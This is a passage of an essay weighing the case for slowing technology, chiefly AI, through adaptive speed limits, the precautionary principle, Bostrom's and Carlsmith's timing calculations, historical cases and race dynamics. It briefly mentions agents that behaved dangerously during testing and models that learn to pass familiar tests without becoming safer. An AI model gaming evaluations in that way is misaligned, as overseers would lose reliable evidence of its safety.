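It also suggests using a technology on a small scale when only use reveals the harm. Suppose a year's trial at a tenth of full scale brings a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and exposes a bad technology with probability *q*. The trial is worth 12.8 + 54*q*, so it is better than immediate deployment once *q* exceeds about 0.13, the same threshold as for waiting. But harm is not always proportional to scale. A small release of the self-copying microbes and machines that Joy feared can do as much damage as a large one.

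### A speed limit for technology

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm learns by doing, because a larger scale reveals more about the technology's effects, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear at any scale. Learning by doing may commit society to something dangerous, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

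More of the technology benefits society if it is good and does more harm if it is bad. The firm is too eager from society's point of view, because it bears only part of the harm or collects an outsized share of the gains. A regulator can tax or restrict the firm, but doesn't know exactly how eager it is or what it has learned privately.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far she would scale the technology if she ran it herself, using only what she knows, and caps it at that level. The firm may do as it likes up to the cap and pays nothing. The regulator moves the cap as new information arrives, whether from use of the technology or from the passage of time.

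The paper's first theorem is that no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the firm has learned and however eager it is. The cap stops the firm from going faster than the regulator would, so the firm can depart from her plan only by going slower. An eager firm that goes slower must have learned something bad, or be waiting for news that could change its mind. Society has less appetite for the risk than the firm does, so it would want the same caution. The regulator can therefore leave the firm alone below the cap.

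The invented technology shows why. Suppose a firm would receive all of the benefit but bear only a third of the harm. It values immediate deployment at 80 − 20 = 60 and waiting at 52 + 20*q*, so it waits only if *q* is above 0.4. Waiting is better for society whenever *q* is above 0.13. The firm therefore needs a limit when *q* is between 0.13 and 0.4, but above 0.4 it would wait without one.

A regulator might announce a schedule of taxes and then want to change it once the firm has responded. A firm that expects the change will respond differently from the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their second theorem that, when a technology comes in a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee against every kind of learning and eagerness in the model and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. This is an advantage because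 governments find it hard to bind their successors.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. If the firm could easily withdraw a product, there would be less reason to limit how fast it scaled up. If the firm were more cautious than society, a cap would not speed it up. A vaccine maker might be in this position if it would face lawsuits over side effects but could not charge for most of the vaccine's benefits. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals that might go ahead while that firm waited. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how anyone would monitor and enforce the limit.

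The theorems also don't specify how fast is too fast. The cap could allow rapid growth or none, depending on the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done during testing. The disclosure weakens their point about harm but supports their point about learning, since a test had revealed the danger.

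Time can also be useful to people who learn nothing new about the technology. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post from August, argues that society's institutions are already fragile and need time to adapt to AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo can include this in their model by letting a bad technology turn into a good one as people write laws or improve safety research. They assume that a technology's harms are harder to mitigate at larger scales. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, recalculated to account for this.

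Current proposals for AI only partly match this design. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when acceleration would overwhelm institutions. This is close to an adaptive limit, but Leicht complains that nobody knows how to implement it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic adopted a "speed limit" in November of 14 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. A fixed number of days is easy to check, but it does not automatically get longer when the evidence is bad.

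A government must also be able to slow a technology down before it can benefit from doing so. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* interprets the AI workers' July statement as an argument for building this ability. The necessary tools would cost money even if nobody used them, as insurance does, but someone who opposes slowing AI today could still think them worth having.

### The precautionary principle

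All of these calculations need numbers, or at least a regulator who could supply them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, standard decision theory suits situations where people know the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. Many people turn to the precautionary principle when they cannot.

The weak forms of the precautionary principle hold that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack "full scientific certainty". The strong forms put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which came out of a meeting of environmentalists, scientists and officials, does this for any threat to health or the environment, serious or not. Some versions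 go further and would prohibit a risky activity until scientists showed that the damage would not occur.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak forms of the precautionary principle. He calls them a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before acting. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

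He rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. For example, a country that refuses to build nuclear plants for fear of accidents may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. Jonas's rule about forecasts of doom has the same problem.

Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook the rest. They mind losses more than missed gains and assume that nature is benign. They also fear whatever comes easily to mind, neglect how unlikely it is, and forget that regulation has side effects. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease. With AI, selective attention could lead people to focus on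 an accident and overlook the illnesses that a delayed system might have cured. It could also lead them to overlook a disaster that has never happened, because a product they already enjoy is easier to picture.

Some defenders of the precautionary principle think Sunstein has attacked an exaggerated version of it. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that shifting the burden of proof makes firms research the dangers of their products before harm occurs, without demanding zero risk or ignoring trade-offs. If Sachs is right, a burden of proof can raise *q*, because the firm often has better access to the technology than anyone else and now has a reason to study it. But the firm also has a reason to conclude that its product is safe, so someone else would need to check its research.

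The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrows the range of cases to which the precautionary principle applies. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he borrows John Rawls's idea that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad if three conditions hold: they have little basis for assigning probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and they could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Gardiner also limits the principle to "realistic outcomes", which excludes fanciful disasters.

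Gardiner's principle escapes Sunstein's objection because its conditions will seldom favour two opposite courses at once. But it gives no advice in many hard cases. It does not apply to the invented technology, for instance, because the probabilities are known. For AI, the hardest condition to satisfy is probably that the gains matter little, and Max More, for one, would hardly agree that they do. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured what people mean by caution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture this better.

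Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, answers Sunstein with a test of consistency. Anyone who invokes the precautionary principle must specify how serious a harm has to be, and how good the evidence for it has to be, to justify precautions. If there is equally good evidence that a precaution could itself cause harm that serious, the principle in that form cannot justify it, and the person must set a stricter standard or find another precaution. Among precautions that pass, Steel favours the less costly ones.

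This test seems to favour milder forms of restraint. A permanent ban on AI might leave people without a defence against some future plague, the kind of catastrophe the ban was supposed to prevent. That objection is harder to make against a three-month delay before a release, but whether the delay achieves anything depends on what people can learn in three months.

Philosophers also disagree about how much weight the worst case should get. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier proofs that precautionary rules conflict with other plausible requirements of rational choice. The extended proofs cover situations where people lack probabilities or cannot compare the values at stake, which defenders had thought the precautionary principle suited best. Lara Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), shows how to give worst cases extra weight while still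 considering other outcomes.

Giving harm even moderate extra weight can change the answer. A government that counted the harm from the hypothetical technology double would value immediate deployment at 80 − 120 = −40. Waiting a year and then deploying unless researchers had found a problem would be worth −48 + 120*q*. If *q* were below 0.4, giving up the technology would be better than either plan. People who agree on all the facts may therefore disagree about whether to slow a technology down or give it up, because they differ over how much a disaster should count.

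### Slow as a way to be fast

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (September 2026), the writer Venkatesh Rao argued that accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, have reason to support pacing because it serves progress. The essay's subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying.

Evidence could count for or against this view because it is a claim about results. Slowing down speeds up progress overall if it prevents setbacks that would cause longer delays. Suppose that a serious accident would lead governments to shut down AI development for two years. A two-month delay would then save time on average if it cut the probability of the accident by more than about eight percentage points. Nuclear power offers some support for the view, since its accidents helped to slow its development. Cars are evidence against it,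 since they have killed people in great numbers for more than a century and no government has responded by halting the industry.

The saying works for soldiers because they use slow practice to get their movements right. A developer that stopped for two months and studied nothing would just be two months behind. Accelerationists who accepted Rao's case would have no reason to keep waiting once the delay stopped preventing setbacks, even if other people still saw dangers worth studying. They might therefore support the same slowdown as someone who fears AI but want to end it much sooner.

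## The view that holding back costs more than it saves

Rao was addressing people who normally think slowing a technology does more harm than the technology itself would. In their view, a mature society takes risks, watches what happens and corrects its mistakes.

### Innovation by default

Max More followed his reply to Joy with a rule meant to replace the precautionary principle. His proactionary principle, which grew out of a 2004 Extropy Institute summit, starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Anyone who wants to restrict a technology must therefore justify the restriction and account for its drawbacks, including the benefits people would miss. More would deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones and take natural risks as seriously as artificial ones. He would consider a restriction only against a harm that is probable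 and severe, and would set a date for reconsidering the restriction.

These rules would easily allow some restraints, such as a ban on prescribing thalidomide to pregnant women. More's principle differs most from the strong precautionary principle when the evidence is thin, because the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. An untested chemical would stay off the market under the Wingspread Declaration, but would probably go on sale under More's rules.

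Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made a similar case in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that governments should let people try new technologies and business models by default, and deal with problems as they arise. He often cites the internet of the 1990s, when the US government let people open websites and online shops without asking permission, and hardly anyone foresaw what they would build. Thierer thinks that governments prevent the best outcomes when they base policy on the worst case.

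He takes part of his argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely through trial and error. For example, engineers learned to make safe boilers partly from boilers that exploded. If a government forbids any trial that might end in error, people stop learning this way.

Trial and error works less well where, as Collingridge warned, mistakes are slow to discover or hard to correct. Thierer makes an exception for extreme cases, where the harm is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. This doesn't settle much about AI, because many people who want to slow it down think a catastrophe is unlikely but still far too likely to accept. Human extinction with a five percent chance of happening would be irreversible and catastrophic but not probable.

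In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". He also called the precautionary principle deeply immoral and blamed it for holding back nuclear power. The word "murder" is hard to defend, since a regulator who delays a product in good faith isn't trying to kill anyone. By the same standard, a developer whose product killed people would be a murderer too. But Andreessen is right that a decision to wait can harm people, and that whoever makes it is partly responsible for that harm.

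Opponents of restraint have answered each recent call to slow AI. When the 2023 open letter proposed a six-month pause, *Stop the AI Pause*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, replied that the most needed pause was one on "dystopian AI thinking". *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) opposed pacing in the same month that Amodei called for it. Ravi Kumar S is the chief executive of Cognizant, an IT services company, and he told investors in October that modernising clients' systems, building AI agents into their operations and related work were a multibillion-dollar opportunity (Gandharv, 2026, *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*). He doesn't object to every limit on AI, since he also wants to tax its use, according to TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026).

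### Bostrom's surgery

Most of these writers say that people die because of delay, but they don't work out how much danger people should accept to save those lives. Bostrom (2026) attempts this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and favours moving fairly fast, although he had earlier compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but a patient who refuses the surgery still has heart disease. He thinks humanity is like that patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

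He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average, instead of the roughly 40 they have left now. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33 percent.

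This calculation includes only people who are alive today. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective, and contrasts it with an impersonal one that includes everyone who might ever live. From the impersonal perspective, extinction would destroy every future generation as well as the present one. Waiting would also do less harm, because people born later could enjoy the long lives that those who died in the meantime had missed. In 2003, Bostrom showed that even a very long delay could be best from this perspective if it lowered the risk of extinction. He has said he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered, but thinks it is worth working out as one part of a more plausible view.

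### Why the delays come out short

People can also launch later, once safety research has made success more likely. Bostrom's model therefore has a yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₀ = 1/40, and a much lower one after a successful launch, *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe is *p*₀ today and falls at a rate *r* as research continues. If the launch happens after *t* years, people can expect to live for

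(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

more years. The first part is the time they live while waiting. The second multiplies the probability of surviving the wait by the probability that the launch succeeds, and then by the 1,400 years that follow.

This total is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). If research halves the risk every year, *r* is about 0.69 and the threshold is about 3.4 percent. The initial risk affects only how long it takes to reach the threshold, which is 4.9 years from 99 percent and 3.9 years from 50 percent. This is why Bostrom can assume that launching immediately would almost certainly cause a catastrophe and still recommend a fairly short delay.

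The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula for the threshold.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 99% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

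An early launch can also be best when the risk falls very slowly. In the model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only one percent of its value a year, people gain too little from waiting, so it is best to launch at once.

That last recommendation is sensitive to its assumptions. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, the best wait in the same case is 29 years, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once becomes best again. When Bostrom then assumes that additional years matter less to people who already have many, the best wait is 4.4 years. The recommendations hardly change when safety research halves the risk each year, so his case for short delays is much stronger if that research is productive.

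Bostrom expects research to be most productive just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test the system itself, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment.

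He also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The developer tests it each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. The developer does better by using the results to decide when to launch than by fixing a date in advance. This plan is a form of restraint similar to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

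Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could make things worse. If it came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse a later one that would have helped. A government might exempt its military or keep a temporary ban indefinitely. Computer chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance in a dangerous leap when it ended. He finds it less risky for a leading developer to slow down while it is still ahead, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

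The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides about their own body, but whoever launches a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would rather live out a normal life and leave the world to their children.

Adding up years of life causes a further problem. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. By the simple model's measure, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would then be worthwhile, because the survivors would live so long. He has answered that the simple model measures only life expectancy and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. That is a fair answer, but it means the 97 percent figure is of very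 little use to a government deciding what to do.

### Carlsmith's arithmetic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, discussed Bostrom's paper in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He accepts Bostrom's approach of comparing how much a year's delay reduces the danger from AI with how much danger people face from everything else in that year, but he thinks the comparison favours a longer delay.

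About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic, or roughly 10 percent over a century. He concludes that even if a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, and the higher one to someone who cares mainly about people alive now. Carlsmith thinks safety research could quite easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

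Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is more than three times the current rate of 0.75 percent, and Carlsmith thinks it is significantly too high. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years an average person has left, but people die at a low rate when they are young and a high rate when they are old. For a delay of a few years, the current rate seems right. Over several decades, the people alive today would grow old, and their death rate would rise towards Bostrom's figure or beyond it.

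The choice of death rate can greatly change the best wait. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, replacing Bostrom's death rate with Carlsmith's lengthens the best wait from 2.6 years to 4.4. If the risk starts at the same level but falls by only 10 percent of its value a year, the best wait goes from 8 months to about 11 years, although the 11-year figure is somewhat too high because it ignores that people would age in the meantime.

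Carlsmith also calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at stake, though he grants that Bostrom leaves them out for the sake of the analysis. If future people count, the deaths of present people are only part of the loss from a catastrophe, which strengthens the case for waiting.

The same arithmetic weakens some arguments for restraint. If the risk from AI is only 1 percent, a two-year delay can reduce it by at most one percentage point, but about 1.5 percent of people will die in those two years. Carlsmith therefore objects to demanding a formal proof of safety before development continues. He also warns that other dangers may grow during a delay, for instance if existing AI helps people make biological weapons.

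Nobody has measured how fast the risk from AI would fall. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed and 40 percent after a 12-month pause. This 35-point drop is about forty times the reduction Carlsmith needs. Amodei still calls a pause undesirable and thinks the risk can become very small with the right choices. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland replied that making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown.

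A slow fall in risk can still justify waiting. Bringing the risk down from 50 percent to 1 percent over 20 years would mean an average reduction of about 2.5 percentage points a year, well above Carlsmith's threshold, though the last few years might not meet it. However, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a laboratory is exposed to danger from the systems it already has while it studies them, so a month's delay helps only if it reduces the risk of later work by more than the risk that month adds. A laboratory with a growing supply of computing power may also move faster once it resumes development.

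### Japan's reactors and golden rice

Researchers have estimated the harm caused by restraint in a few cases. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied one in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's utilities took every reactor in the country offline within 14 months and burned imported fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions, and people used less electricity, including for heating.

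Prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. The three economists could therefore compare regions to see how higher prices affected electricity use and, in turn, deaths in cold weather. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 cities they studied. By comparison, the evacuation around the plant caused about 1,230 deaths. The cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere.

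The government also ran campaigns to save electricity, and the economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns raised deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. The effects of the campaigns are hard to separate completely from those of the price changes, though both followed from the shutdown. The 2019 estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and counting them would make the shutdown look worse.

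A more serious criticism of the comparison with the evacuation is that the accident had already happened, so the shutdown could only prevent deaths from another one. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the shutdown would have had to avert about a one in ten chance of an accident that killed 46,000 people. This seems unlikely, since most estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from a few thousand to tens of thousands. Japan would probably have lost fewer lives if it had kept its safest reactors running while inspectors examined the rest.

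Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the harm done by a longer delay in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014). Scientists engineered golden rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Using a model of option value, they estimated that India's delay made sense only if its government thought the rice would cost at least $199 million a year over about a decade. They also estimated that the delay had led to the loss of around 1.4 million years of life in India.

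That number is much less certain than the Japanese one. No country was growing golden rice commercially, so Wesseler and Zilberman had to assume how many people would eat it and how much it would help. In 2006, Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim had calculated that golden rice could save India between 0.2 million and 1.4 million healthy years of life each year, depending on such assumptions.

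Golden Rice may also not have been ready. The first version, from 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and its developers didn't announce a much richer one until 2005. In 2016, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary rice, and that activists were not mainly to blame for the delay. If they are right, the delay was partly due to technical problems rather than restraint. Opponents have certainly held the rice back since then. The Philippines approved it for cultivation in 2021, but a court there stopped it in 2024.

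### A delay that paid

In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already sold in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's report that the drug might damage nerves, and asked whether it was safe in pregnancy. In November, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Richardson-Merrell gave up its application the following March.

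Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, about half of them in West Germany. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples to try on patients. The United States had more than three times West Germany's population, so sales on the same scale there would probably have harmed thousands more.

Kelsey's delay did little harm, because patients could take other sedatives, although those were more dangerous in an overdose. It also lasted long enough for people to discover that thalidomide caused birth defects. But critics of restraint can fairly point out that the evidence came from women who had taken the drug in countries that approved it hastily. If every country had waited without testing thalidomide on suitable pregnant animals, doctors might have learned nothing about the birth defects until the drug went on sale.

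Giving up thalidomide permanently would also have been a mistake, because doctors later found that it helps people with a painful complication of leprosy and with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

### Why the victims of delay are harder to see

Parents could see what thalidomide had done to their child, and the injuries were so unusual that doctors could trace them to the drug. A pensioner who died in a cold flat in Japan probably had a heart attack or stroke, as many people do every winter. Neidell and his colleagues could estimate how many deaths higher electricity prices had caused, but nobody could tell the families which people would have lived if electricity had been cheaper.

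Officials have more to fear from approving a bad product than from delaying a good one. Congressional committees had often investigated the FDA's drug approvals, but Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency, complained in 1974 that he could not find a single case in which a committee had investigated its failure to approve a drug.

In 1962, Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring proof that new drugs worked. The law may have harmed patients without their knowing it, since few could have named a drug it had kept from them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists thought he blamed the law for too much, since the number of new drugs also fell in Britain.

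The victims of delay are easier to notice when they know what they are waiting for. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its reviews. Nobody can protest in the same way over delays to a cure that a future AI might discover.

This supports the case against restraint only up to a point. The bias that Schmidt described may not apply to an unprecedented disaster such as an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, because no one would be left to hold an inquiry. It is also easy to invent hidden victims of delay, since someone who credits AI with every cure of the next century can make any delay look deadly.

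### What evidence would settle it

For most drugs and crops, people can measure both the harm that another month's delay would prevent and the benefit it would postpone. For example, a government could introduce golden rice in some districts a year before others and compare children's health and farmers' yields. Japan's regulators could have estimated each reactor's accident risk and compared it with the deaths that its electricity would prevent.

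AI is a harder case because nobody can observe a fall of one percentage point in the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers could still measure how much people learn during a delay, for instance by planting dangerous faults in a model and recording how many of them independent evaluators find each month. If the evaluators found most of the faults in the first month and hardly any more in the third, a fourth month of the same tests would probably achieve little, but if they were still finding many, there would be good reason to continue. Developers would also have to show that their repairs worked on tests they had not seen, since a model can learn to pass a familiar test without becoming safer.

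Opponents of a delay should say which benefits would arrive later because of it. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day applies to delaying a superintelligence that would prevent those deaths. It doesn't apply to every month in which a company holds back a somewhat better model, especially if medical researchers can keep using the current one. A pause would postpone a new drug if chemists were waiting for a better model to design it, but it might make no difference if the drug was already waiting for clinical trials.

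## The view that holding back alone favours careless rivals

Someone can accept that a delay would save lives and still refuse to delay alone. Bostrom and Carlsmith compare a world that waits with a world that goes ahead, but a company or government decides only for itself. If it stops while a less careful rival carries on, the world may get the same technology from worse hands. More's warning about disarmament can be set out as an argument:

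1. Someone will build the technology whether or not the careful actor does.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely determine what it does to everyone else.
3. The careful actor would build it more safely, or use it better, than the rival who would otherwise be first.
4. So the careful actor should not hold back.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied mainly on the first two premises when he called an international treaty on AI safety fanciful. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes him as writing that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". He expected the temptation to break any agreement to be too great. The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and so threaten to retaliate. But if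 the people who fear superintelligence are right, building it and using it are the same act, and a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes premise 2. Writing in TIME in 2023, she considered the worry that a safer laboratory's pause might leave the future to a more reckless one, and replied that the AI itself may win the race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The horses may hold treasure or soldiers, and it isn't wise to join in just because other cities are pulling. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a race must be worth winning because it exists. It is weaker if a careful builder could make its own horse much safer than a rival's.

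*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that people overestimate the gains from winning. It adds an objection to premise 1, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company that speeds up because it expects a rival to do so may cause the rival to speed up.

### George's job

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which all three premises seem to hold and the conclusion is still doubtful. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will not go away if George refuses, and that the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

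A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks this is wrong because people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Opposing these weapons may be one of the commitments on which George has built his life. If he has to give up that commitment whenever a keener candidate appears, other people's plans will determine what he does. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

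Williams thought that preventing harm can sometimes matter more than refusing to do it oneself. In his companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one himself. Williams suspected that Jim should accept, though he denied that this was obvious. A developer convinced that its rival would probably cause human extinction seems closer to Jim than to George, because so many lives depend on the choice. Unlike Jim, though, the developer has to guess what will happen if it refuses.

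In a 1975 essay, Jonathan Glover, who defends judging acts by their results, looked for an answer to the excuse "it makes no difference whether or not I do it" that did not depend on integrity. The essay appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He begins by noting that the excuse would permit even working as a hired killer, since someone else will always be willing to do it. He then asks what other effects a scientist's decision to work on chemical weapons would have.

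A scientist who refuses on principle can do something more useful and may make the work a little less respectable among colleagues, whereas a rival candidate who fails to get the job does neither. The refuser can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same choice, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling it.

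These side effects are probably larger for a leading AI company than for one chemist. Williams thought George too obscure for his decision to set a precedent, but rivals, employees and governments watch what a leading developer does. Glover admitted that side effects would not always be enough to justify refusing. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have better reasons to accept the job than to refuse it.

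Glover was also less sympathetic than Williams to people who refuse whatever the results. In his Nobel lecture, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn gave the principle that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover objected that other people may suffer because someone refuses to take part in a wrong. He thought we can admire the honesty and courage of someone who follows the principle and still think the decision wrong. The same could be true of a company that gives up a technology, so its restraint might be good evidence of its character without showing that it chose well.

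A company might say that its share of the danger is tiny, which Glover treats as a different excuse. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total. A developer that adds slightly to the pressure on everyone else to hurry would then be responsible for a share of the haste.

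### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

George's refusal does not change what the other candidate wants, but in a race, the rival's choice may depend on what the careful actor does. It does not if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each will hunt the stag if confident that the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence is one, because the race is so dangerous to everyone in it.

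Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example, drawing on Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If a rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent, and otherwise the resulting world order is between the other two in value.

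Carlsmith does not say how good each world order would be, so this example uses illustrative values of 1 for your own victory and 0 for extinction. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to you, while holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared outcome. Rushing alone is therefore better for you only if the shared outcome is worth less than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

Now suppose that the rival's victory is worth 0.5 to you and the shared outcome 0.75. If both countries rush, assume that each is equally likely to finish first and that only the winner's system matters. The value to you is then:

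| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. If you are certain that the rival will rush, rushing is the better choice, as the argument from careless rivals recommends. But holding back is better if you think the rival is more than about 46 percent likely to hold back too. Premise 1 treats the rival's decision as settled, and in a stag hunt that belief can be self-fulfilling.

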